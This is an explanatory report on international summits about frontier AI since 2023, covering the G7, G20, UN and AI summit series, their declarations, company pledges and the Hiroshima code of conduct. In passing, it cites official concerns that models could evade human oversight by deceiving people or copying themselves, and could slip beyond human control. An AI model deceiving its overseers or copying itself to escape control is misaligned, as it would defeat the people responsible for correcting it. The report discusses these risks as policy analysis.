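# Summits on advanced AI: voluntary codes and the role of AI companies

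## What are these summits, and what can they decide?

Since 2023, heads of government have met at least twice a year to discuss the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of these meetings are summits of the G7, a yearly forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom (UK) and the United States (US), with the European Union (EU). Others belong to a series of summits on AI alone, which the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The G20, a larger group that includes China and India, and the United Nations (UN) have also taken up the subject. These discussions have produced declarations, a code of conduct for AI developers and several sets of company pledges, almost all of them voluntary. In June 2026, the G7 leaders held the last session of their summit with the heads of major AI companies.

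### Why frontier AI is an international matter

Most of these texts concern frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems that companies build on them. A model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, images and computer code. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software or look for weak points in a bank's network. The models that count as frontier AI change as the technology advances, so in 2026 a promise that governments or companies made about frontier AI in 2023 applies to models that nobody had seen then.

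In the Paris Call of November 2026, governments and AI companies wrote that they were acting together because "Frontier models transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact" (quoted from the version in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They added that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. A company can train a model in one country, run it in data centres in another and sell access almost everywhere. Someone who misuses it may live in a country whose regulators have no authority over the company.

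The risks that officials and executives raise vary widely. Executives of three leading AI companies briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that they spoke amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and slip beyond human control. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk is the most immediate threat to financial stability.

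Governments also have a reason to act together, because a country that puts strict rules on its own developers is at an immediate disadvantage while developers elsewhere carry on. They want the technology too, and the signatories of the Paris Call list its widespread adoption among their aims. So the same meetings deal with both promoting AI and making it safe, and the balance between the two varies with the host.

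### How the G7 works

The G7 began in 1975, when six leaders met at Rambouillet in France after the first oil crisis. Canada joined a year later. Two of the founders, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, had attended large international meetings as finance ministers and disliked the formality. According to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview*, they wanted leaders to talk directly, and the group's lack of a legal basis was intentional. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025) says the group still has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". The EU takes part in full, through the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission, but is not counted as one of the seven.

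The G7 has a presidency instead of a staff. Each calendar year, one of the seven countries hosts the summit, organises the ministers' and experts' meetings and provides the resources for them. The host also sets the agenda and decides which other countries to invite. Italy held the presidency in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026.

The G7 has no rules of procedure, so a new presidency does not have to continue what an earlier one began. Japan started the G7's work on advanced AI, the Hiroshima AI Process, during its 2023 presidency, and Italy followed it up. Under Canada, the leaders' statement on AI was about getting businesses, especially small and medium-sized ones, to use AI.

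Each leader has a sherpa, a personal negotiator who prepares the summit (the name comes from the Himalayan guides). In France the president's diplomatic adviser does this job for both the G7 and the G20, with a "sous-sherpa" from the foreign ministry as deputy. The sherpas work out the final declaration and the leaders' other announcements. Ministers meet separately, by subject. France planned seven ministerial tracks for 2026, one of them digital, along with almost 60 working groups and 13 "engagement groups" for civil society. The work runs all year. The summit was in June, but *The Road to France's 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026), by the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, lists meetings of foreign, finance and trade ministers, and a leaders' statement on Ukraine, before the middle of March.

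*About G7*, an introduction on an online archive of G7 and G20 documents, explains that G7 members usually decide by consensus. In practice, one determined leader can keep a sentence out of a text. One way to deal with this is to write shorter texts on single subjects. At Apulia in 2024, the leaders issued one document of 19,795 words. They issued no joint communiqué at Kananaskis in Canada in 2025 or at Evian in France in 2026. The nine Evian statements total 9,161 words.

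Observers disagree about what the missing communiqué means. The US think tank Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), in *What Does the G7 Do?*, takes it as a sign of deepening divisions. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, counts 182 commitments in the nine statements, against an average of 151 at earlier summits, and notes that every leader, including US President Donald Trump, agreed to all of them. Both readings can be right, because separate statements let leaders agree where they can and drop the rest, and a count of commitments doesn't measure what they dropped. None of the nine statements was about frontier AI, although the leaders had spent their final session with the heads of AI companies. The closest was a call for a safer digital space for children.

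Guests back individual texts, which makes it harder to tell who has agreed to what. The leaders of India, Brazil, South Korea, Kenya and Egypt all supported the call on children's safety. Of those five, only South Korea and Kenya supported the declaration on migrant smuggling. Australia, which was not among the five, supported the declaration on critical minerals.

G7 leaders can agree on a position and on what each government will try to do. No treaty backs their promises, so they have no legal duty to keep them. The group has no budget of its own, so members pay for whatever they have promised. It also has no penalty for a member that breaks its word. Governments imposed the G7 sanctions on Russia under their own laws, and on a country outside the group, so those sanctions are not an exception.

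The G7 exerts influence through national governments and other organisations. The French Foreign Ministry credits it with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and with contributing to the 2021 agreement on international taxation. CFR notes that critics say the group often fails to follow through.

### The other forums

The G20 also works through a rotating presidency and sherpas, but has a much wider membership of nineteen countries, the EU and the African Union. By CFR's figures, its member states account for about 85 percent of the world's economic output, compared with roughly 45 percent for the G7. China, India, Brazil and Russia are all members. This broader membership gives an agreed text more reach but makes agreement harder. Like the G7, the G20 cannot compel anyone to follow what it agrees.

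The AI summit series is even looser. A government offers to host, chooses a theme, and invites other governments, companies, researchers and civil society. At the 2025 Paris summit, for example, Swiss minister Albert Rösti expressed interest in hosting, according to the Swiss Federal Council. A year later, at the New Delhi summit, Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced that Geneva would host next, and Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates would follow in 2028.

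The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a treaty organisation of mostly rich countries with a permanent staff in Paris. The G7 has no permanent staff, so its leaders give the OECD work that has to continue after a presidency ends. For advanced AI, the OECD acts as a kind of secretariat, running the questionnaire through which companies report how they apply the G7's code of conduct. It can collect and publish the answers, but it cannot punish a company for a bad one.

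The UN has the widest membership of these bodies. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Security Council is the only body discussed here that can bind states, since the UN Charter obliges members to carry out its decisions. But each of its five permanent members has a veto, including the US and China, where most developers of frontier AI are based. It is hard to imagine either country accepting binding limits it did not want.

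### Soft law and the four kinds of text

Soft law is lawyers' term for written commitments that are meant to guide conduct but are not legally binding. A state or company that breaks one risks its reputation and perhaps some goodwill, but it does not violate international law as a state that breaks a treaty does. Governments choose soft law because they can agree on it within months, without parliamentary ratification, and can revise it as the technology changes. It also lets companies take part, which treaties between states ordinarily do not. Soft law can also matter indirectly. Stan argues that agreed G20 language becomes the reference point that national governments cite when they act at home.

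The summit texts on AI come in four kinds, and the difference lies in who has promised.

Only governments take on commitments in a declaration by governments. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is one example. The Paris Statement of February 2025, which the US and the UK did not sign, is another. A company cannot break such a declaration because it made no promises in it.

Governments also write codes for companies. The Hiroshima code, which the G7 issued in October 2023, sets out 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code is voluntary, so a developer may adopt it, ignore it or follow only parts of it. A developer can sensibly be accused of breaching the code only after it has publicly said that it will comply.

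At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In a pledge of this kind, the companies make the promises, and governments host and witness the signing. Outsiders can compare what a named company promised with what it later did, but they cannot demand that a government do the checking, because the governments did not promise to.

Governments and companies jointly signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. French President Emmanuel Macron had gathered around 50 participants in Paris and online, including heads of government, leaders of AI laboratories and researchers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the company signatories. The drawback of a joint text is that "we" covers both a president and a chief executive,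 which can leave it unclear which of them is responsible for what.

A text's title is a poor guide to what kind of text it is, and the list of signatories is more informative. The French president's office published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) as a call, while the Dutch foreign ministry published the same text as a declaration.

### The next meetings

G20 leaders meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami that the US president's family owns. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts expect AI may be a major topic. The US has held the G20 presidency since December 2025 and has cut back the agenda. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* lists Chinese objections and a disagreement with South Africa among the obstacles to agreed outcomes.

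The best indication of what leaders might agree on AI comes from a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Beforehand, a White House official said the US would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, and Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The ministers reached consensus on a statement. Its six headings, listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), include pro-innovation policy, workforce skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains, but not safety.

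China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, argued at the ministers' meeting that the UN should be the main channel for setting standards. Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reports this and describes the ministers' statement as preparation for the December summit. If the leaders agree a text on AI, it will probably be more about growth than frontier risks, though that is a guess from one meeting.

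The US, which asked the G20 to build nothing new, then takes over the G7 presidency for 2027. It will host that summit as well and control the G7's agenda and guest list. It is unclear whether the US will continue the Hiroshima AI Process or invite company heads again.

The fifth summit in the AI series will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the summit's two priorities as prosperity through AI and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the summit.

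### Summits and texts, May 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Host | Type of text | Who signed or agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | G7 summit, Hiroshima | Japan | Declaration by governments | G7 leaders |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima code | Japan (G7 presidency) | Code addressed to companies | G7 leaders |
| November 2023 | AI summit, Bletchley Park | UK | Declaration by governments | 28 countries and the EU |
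| May 2024 | AI summit, Seoul | South Korea and UK | Declaration by governments | 10 countries and the EU |
| May 2024 | AI summit, Seoul | South Korea and UK | Pledge signed by companies | 16 companies at first |
| June 2024 | G7 summit, Apulia | Italy | Declaration by governments | G7 leaders |
| February 2025 | AI summit, Paris | France and India | Declaration by governments | About 60 governments and organisations, without the US and the UK |
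| June 2025 | G7 summit, Kananaskis | Canada | Declaration by governments | G7 leaders |
| February 2026 | AI summit, New Delhi | India | Declaration by governments; pledge signed by companies | Dozens of governments; AI companies |
| June 2026 | G7 summit, Evian | France | Declarations by governments, none on frontier AI | G7 leaders, with guests on some texts |
| July 2026 | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | UN | Discussion | Not a signing event |
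| September 2026 | G20 ministers' meeting, Chapel Hill | US | Declaration by governments | G20 ministers |
| September 2026 | Security Council briefing, New York | UN | Briefing | Not a signing event |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | France | Text signed by both | Governments and AI companies |
| December 2026 | G20 summit, Miami | US | Not yet known | Leaders meet on 14 and 15 December |

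## What have governments declared about advanced AI since 2023, and who refused to sign?

The declarations that governments have made on their own partly fit a pattern that people who follow AI summits often describe, in which governments began with the fear of catastrophe in 2023, turned to growth in 2025, and came partway back to safety during 2026. But the G7 and the AI summit series started from different concerns, and the leaders' texts of 2026 contain much less about frontier AI than their host's account of the talks suggests.

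### Bletchley Park and Seoul

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU published the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most capable AI models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The signatories worried that someone might misuse a model, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, or that developers might lose control of a model because its behaviour did not match what people intended.

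In response, the governments promised to build a scientific understanding of the risks together, while each country would write its own policies. The declaration does not limit the training or release of models.

The US and China, where most developers of frontier AI are based, both signed the declaration, which warned of catastrophe. China's signature was the diplomatic surprise. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had faced objections at home to inviting China, and he answered that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage the leading AI powers.

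The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two government texts. In one, the Seoul Declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU named safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. Growth was therefore an official aim of the summits eight months before Donald Trump returned to the White House, and well before the Paris summit, which is usually blamed for making it one.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement the next day, with more technical content. They wanted to identify thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". The idea is to decide in advance which abilities in a model would be too dangerous without extra safeguards, so that nobody has to argue about it after the model exists. One of their examples was a model that gives real help to a terrorist group seeking chemical or biological weapons. Another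 was a model that can evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China took part in their meeting but did not sign. (Companies made their own promises about thresholds at the same summit.)

### The Paris Statement and the two refusals

The governments that met in Paris in February 2025 did not take up the thresholds. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) does not contain the words "threshold", "frontier" or "catastrophic". The signatories set out six priorities, and the first is "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides". Others concern jobs, market concentration and the environment. The second priority includes safety as one of seven adjectives: AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent,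 ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

In the one paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on the risks AI poses to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. The paragraph mentions no other specific danger.

The signatories were more practical about inclusion. Nine countries, among them France, Germany, India and Kenya, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on AI's effects on work. The press focused on investment because French President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion for AI in France.

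The published list of signatories includes 57 countries, not counting a duplicate entry for Estonia. China, India and five of the G7 countries signed. The declaration was mainly one by governments, but international organisations and a few private bodies also signed, including one AI company, Hugging Face.

The US and the UK declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said the text did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. This appears to be a complaint that the statement did too little. The British government denied that it was following the US, although avoiding a quarrel with Washington was an obvious benefit.

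The US gave no detailed reason for not signing. The best guide is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that governments should beware of partnerships with authoritarian regimes. But the statement contained little about safety or regulation, so a passage on the UN may have mattered more. Signatories "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate a Global Dialogue on AI governance", and the Trump administration has opposed UN-led governance of AI ever since. This explanation is a guess based on the statement's text and later American conduct.

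Anyone who counts the two refusals as two votes against safety has therefore misread at least the British one.

### New Delhi, where the US endorsed

A year later, the US endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China. When the summit closed, the Indian government counted 88 countries and international organisations as endorsers. Press counts differ, partly because only some include the organisations.

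The governments agreed on very general language. The declaration has seven headings, most of them about spreading the benefits of AI: access to computing resources, skills, scientific research and economic growth. Another heading covers secure and trusted AI, but the recommendations under it are voluntary. The declaration's charter on spreading access to AI is also explicitly voluntary and non-binding.

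Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". His delegation still went on to endorse a global declaration about AI, which creates no body with authority over anyone and contains nothing that the US wasn't already willing to do. American policy had hardly changed since Paris, but India had found wording that did not conflict with it.

### The G7 from Hiroshima to Montréal

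When G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, they focused on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, rather than on catastrophe. They wrote that international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace", and told their ministers to open discussions that might cover copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. This began the Hiroshima AI Process, which had produced a code of conduct for developers by October.

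At Apulia in June 2024, G7 leaders welcomed the code and supported plans to monitor how organisations apply it. They also promised an action plan on AI in the workplace and accepted that "approaches and policy instruments may vary" among members. Pope Francis, the first pope to attend a G7 summit, drew much of the public attention and asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

Economic growth became the main theme in 2025. CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity* describes the aims of the leaders' Kananaskis statement as economic growth, better public services and stronger global cooperation, while also considering social, environmental and ethical challenges.

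In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) calculates that digital matters accounted for 47% of all the commitments in the 2025 Kananaskis declarations, the highest share so far. Yet leaders were saying less about the worst risks of digital technology. When ministers met in Montréal that December, they opened the G7's *Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2025) with "economic competitiveness and prosperity".

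### What the G7 wrote in 2026

France then took over the presidency. Before the Evian summit, the G7 Research Group's *G7 France* (2026) predicted a focus on AI safety and strong international governance.

In Paris on 29 May, the G7's digital and technology ministers made secure AI their first priority in their *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026). They accepted that AI systems may carry risks from design flaws and weak cybersecurity, and that malicious people may use them for cyberattacks or to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They praised the Hiroshima process's revised questionnaire and promised to discuss how to make different risk assessment methods comparable.

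The same ministers wanted "a pro-innovation approach to addressing these risks", and they gave AI adoption, especially by small firms, almost as much space as secure AI. They did not mention the possibility of people losing control of an AI system.

Energy was harder to agree on than security. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that AI's energy impact was a key sticking point with the US, and that the final text covers it only in terms of energy consumption. Negotiators commonly put disputed words in square brackets, and the version that the University of Toronto published still has two stray closing brackets in the energy section, which appear to be left over from the dispute.

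Nineteen days later, the leaders finished their summit at Evian with nine statements. Only one paragraph, in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), covers frontier AI. Citing the rapid advance of frontier models, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks with supervisors, financial institutions and tech companies. They asked the G7's cyber expert group, made up of specialists from financial authorities, to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate". They also encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more with other G7 groups. The paragraph treats frontier AI mainly as a financial and cybersecurity issue, and does not mention weapons, loss of control or testing models before release.

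Bitter also credits the G7 leaders with agreeing unanimously to share data and to develop "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The quoted words come from the leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors, where the stated purpose is "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". That is a sensible goal for chatbots that children use, but it is not an agreement to evaluate frontier models for catastrophic risks.

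The ministers had just praised the Hiroshima process, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leaders' texts did not refer to it. Nobody has publicly explained the omission. A member may have objected, or the process may not have fit into nine short texts on other subjects.

Macron described a much larger agreement in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026). He said that governments must regulate frontier models better, to keep them away from authoritarian regimes and from people who could threaten cybersecurity. He announced that a number of democracies would build a platform to set common standards and share information on security, and said that "This is exactly what we have agreed upon". The platform does not appear in the growth statement or the call on minors, and none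 of the other seven statements is about AI. The leaders may well have agreed to it in conversation, but a government that later changed its mind would not be breaking a published commitment.

Work on the idea continued after the summit. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with foreign counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The digital ministers met online on 20 October, and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI. A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting, so it carries less weight than a declaration that all members adopted.

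The chair's statement goes further in content than anything the G7 produced in May or June. 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, describes it from the Japanese government's provisional translation. France listed risks including misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological purposes, and unintended model behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before a model's release on the market. They also saw a need for G7 members to coordinate how they identify risks and incidents and share information about them.

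The statement is much more tentative about institutions. The G7 already has four groups that touch on frontier AI: one on digital policy, one for cybersecurity agencies, one for financial authorities and one under the foreign ministries. A model that could break into banks would concern all four, and it isn't obvious who would coordinate the response. The ministers considered a dedicated high-level group for such cases, but left it as one of several options and did not decide to create it. For practical work they pointed to existing bodies, including the OECD and the Hiroshima process, which reappeared after being absent at Evian.

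### Did governments turn away from safety and come back?

At the AI summits, governments warned of catastrophe in 2023 and began to define severe risk in 2024, but they dropped both subjects from their 2025 declaration and did not restore them in New Delhi. The G7 had less to drop, because its leaders had started with copyright and disinformation.

Official vocabulary changed even more than the subject matter. Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The US dropped "safety" from its institute's name that June, and the international network of these institutes later did the same. The Hiroshima process had always aimed at "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but in May 2026 the G7 ministers wrote "secure, responsible and trustworthy". They used "safe" and "safety" only when writing about children and the online world.

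The choice between "security" and "safety" matters somewhat, because security usually means protection against people who attack or misuse a system, while safety also covers harm a system does when nobody has attacked it. But the October statement has "security" in its title and includes loss of control, which is a safety problem. Counting how often governments write "safety" would therefore exaggerate how much their positions have changed.

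Who hosted and attended a summit explains more about its text than when it was held. Tanner and colleagues report on the more than 1,500 written submissions to the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first (help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI), while most other groups put safety first. If that is what most governments want, a summit with dozens of them will tend to produce a text about access, as Paris and New Delhi did. The change of American administration also moved summit texts in this direction, for different reasons.

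The return of safety in 2026 is also real, but so far it is mostly the work of France. Safety appears in a chair's statement that France wrote and in the Paris Call of November, which Macron convened. The Call's signatories want AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The leaders' one paragraph at Evian is weak evidence that they have changed their minds, and the statement that G20 ministers agreed in September has no heading for safety. It helped France's case that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds five days before the leaders met AI executives at Evian. Bitter argues that the worldwide shutdown made the other G7 members' dependence on the US plain.

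### Who should be in the room?

Critics of the G7's role say the group leaves out China and most of the world. Bitter concludes that the G7 is forming a framework that "excludes China altogether", which leaves its claim to universal legitimacy in doubt. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, sees practical benefits in how the Evian summit adapted the group's methods, but also "profound questions about legitimacy, representation, and the future direction of global governance".

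The October meeting lends some support to this complaint. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the ministers for the item on protecting young people, but only the G7 members and the OECD were present for the item on frontier AI. The G7 has also chosen not to hold talks with China about frontier AI, though it is willing to do so on other subjects. Six days before the final session at Evian, its members and partners held a videoconference with China about imbalances in the world economy. Macron said it was the first of its kind in over 20 years.

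Japan's answer to the critics is the Hiroshima process's Friends Group, in which 69 countries and the EU voluntarily support the aims of the process. This spreads the G7's ideas, but these countries joined a process that others had already designed. Macron is more open about wanting a smaller group, and described the G7 as "liberal democracies with developed economies" whose partners are other democracies. If one purpose of cooperation is to keep frontier models from authoritarian regimes, it makes little sense to invite those regimes to help write the rules.

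Defenders also say that small groups can agree sooner. Their best example is the G7's 2023 code, which took about five months from the first mandate at Hiroshima to the finished text. At the UN, governments committed in 2024 to a Global Dialogue. They held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. Participants in an expert discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called the Geneva session abstract, although several thought it was a good start.

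US membership in the G7 helps the defenders' case. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the US has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%, so rules that the G7 agreed and carried out would reach most frontier AI. But agreement still depends on the least willing member, which on AI has often been the US, so the group's small size helps only when the US wants a result. The seven struggled over a passage on energy, and in October they got no further than an option for a coordinating group.

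The US objects to international authority over AI. Kratsios argued in New Delhi that AI cannot lead to a better future under bureaucracies and centralised control. The US took part in the UN dialogue in Geneva at working level, and its representative, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. The administration is willing to sign texts with other governments when it has shaped them. In June 2026 it won the support of 34 other countries for a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership" at a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues describe the approach as pro-growth.

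None of the declarations the US has been asked to sign would have created an international body to govern AI. The Paris Statement had no power over any company, and on governance it mostly offered more discussion. This weakens the argument behind the American position, though the objections to such a body are serious. It could slow down American companies while developers elsewhere ignored it, and some of its members would be governments that use AI to control their own populations.

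China's vice-minister of commerce told G20 ministers in September that China wants the UN to be the main channel. China is also building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat, and President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders later that year. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to develop their own AI capabilities, rather than an exclusive club.

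Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were sceptical of the new organisation. They pointed out that it had no Western members and few African ones, and some thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. The objection that critics raise against the G7 therefore also applies to China's alternative. Several participants feared that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would together make people think of AI governance as a contest between two camps. They expected little of substance from the UN General Assembly unless the US and China cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to an incident involving a model that anyone can download.

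## What does the Hiroshima code of conduct ask of AI developers?

The G7 leaders published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The eight-page code lists 11 actions, which range from testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon to supporting digital literacy. In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders called on developers to commit to applying the code.

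The actions contain a good deal of detail about what developers should look at, but very little about what result is good enough or how soon it is due. This makes it hard to show that any developer has broken the code.

### How the G7 drafted it

Yoichi Iida of Japan's communications ministry led the G7's digital working group in 2023, according to *In Conversation with Yoichi Iida* (2024), an event page of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. On 7 September, ministers announced plans for guiding principles and a code, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. The leaders published both less than eight weeks later. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023) reports that governments agreed on the code while the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, was visiting Washington and New York.

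The American developer Inflection AI endorsed the code when it came out, and pointed out in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code builds on promises companies had made at the White House that July.

There are still signs of haste. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* contains a promise to "elaborate an international code of conduct", although the code came out on the same day. Japan's Cabinet Office kept its public consultation on the draft principles open until 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*. The final version had come out six days earlier.

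The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* states that developers "should commit to implementing appropriate safeguards" on their use of personal data, copyrighted material and "other data which could result in harmful model capabilities". The final code only encourages safeguards for privacy and intellectual property, and it drops the words about data that could make a model dangerous. The drafters also added "where technically feasible" to the action on marking AI-generated content, and removed systems that "violate human rights" from the list of those nobody should develop, though systems that pose substantial risks to human rights are still on it. One change strengthened the code by adding evaluation reports to the list of information that developers should share.

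### Principles, code and addressees

The principles and the code have the same 11 headings. The principles have a paragraph or two under each heading, and the code usually has more. For example, only the code lists specific dangers to test for. Both build on the OECD AI Principles of 2019, a much more general set of values for all kinds of AI. In December 2023 the G7 ministers put the principles and the code into a larger policy framework, with a twelfth principle on the responsible use of AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) note in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the code itself still addresses only developers.

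The Hiroshima code of conduct is for organisations working on "the most advanced AI systems", including the leading foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI. These organisations may be companies, universities, charities or public bodies. An organisation "may endorse" the code, but the drafters did not set out how it would do so, or what would happen if it later withdrew its endorsement.

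### Testing, monitoring and reporting

The action on testing is the longest. Developers should test a system at several points, especially before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers should run the tests in secure environments, document them, and try to keep datasets and decisions traceable.

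The code then lists seven kinds of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. By October, the drafters had gone well beyond the G7 leaders' initial concerns in May, which were copyright and disinformation. They were also more specific about the dangers than the leaders were at Evian in 2026.

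Under the Hiroshima code, organisations promise to "devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". A company could claim to have done this after spending one afternoon asking its model about nerve agents. The G7 does not specify a test, a pass mark, or a result that would oblige a developer to hold a model back. It asks only that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks".

After release, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and act on what they find. The G7 encourages them to keep records of reported incidents and to consider paying outsiders who discover flaws. Developers assess the level of risk, which determines how closely they should watch.

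The code's most exact wording is on public reporting. The code asks developers to publish a transparency report for "all new significant releases" and keep it up to date. The report should include, for example, details of safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and red-teaming results. Outsiders can check whether a report exists and what it contains. Developers still decide which releases are significant, but it would be hard to argue that a company's new flagship model isn't significant.

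### Policies, security and the marking of content

Under the code, developers should also write down how they manage risk, disclose those policies, update them regularly and train their staff to follow them. The G7 set no minimum content for the policies, so outsiders can check that one exists but have no G7 standard for judging its quality.

On security, the main concern is model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. The G7 asks for secure storage, limited access, a process for managing vulnerabilities and a programme to detect insider threats. That programme should be consistent with how the company protects its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". This is one of the few benchmarks in the code, but it depends on the company's own practices, so a firm that guards its secrets badly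 could guard its weights equally badly and still meet it. The drafters also did not specify which attackers the weights should be protected from, although a criminal gang is much easier to keep out than a foreign intelligence service.

Where technically feasible, developers should use watermarks or similar techniques so that people can recognise AI-generated content. They should also attach provenance data, which is information about where a picture, recording or text came from, and this data should identify the service that made the content. In the draft, the data was to be "without" information about the user. In the final version it "need not include" such information, so developers may include it.

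### Research, global challenges, standards and data

These four actions are the loosest. Developers "commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" on safety and other risks, but the code sets no amount. They should prioritise AI that helps with the climate crisis, health and education. The G7 also encourages them to contribute to international technical standards and to use those standards where appropriate. Most large AI companies could probably cite something they already do under each heading. The action on climate, health and education isn't a safety measure, and a company could cite a tutoring app as evidence that it complies.

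The G7 encourages developers to manage the quality of training data to reduce harmful bias, and to stop systems from revealing confidential information. The only "should" in the code's action on data concerns compliance with applicable law, which was already required. The code is also weaker on transparency than the principles it is meant to spell out. Under the principles, developers should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", but the code lists transparency as one of several measures they "could" take.

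### "Should", "as appropriate" and other choices

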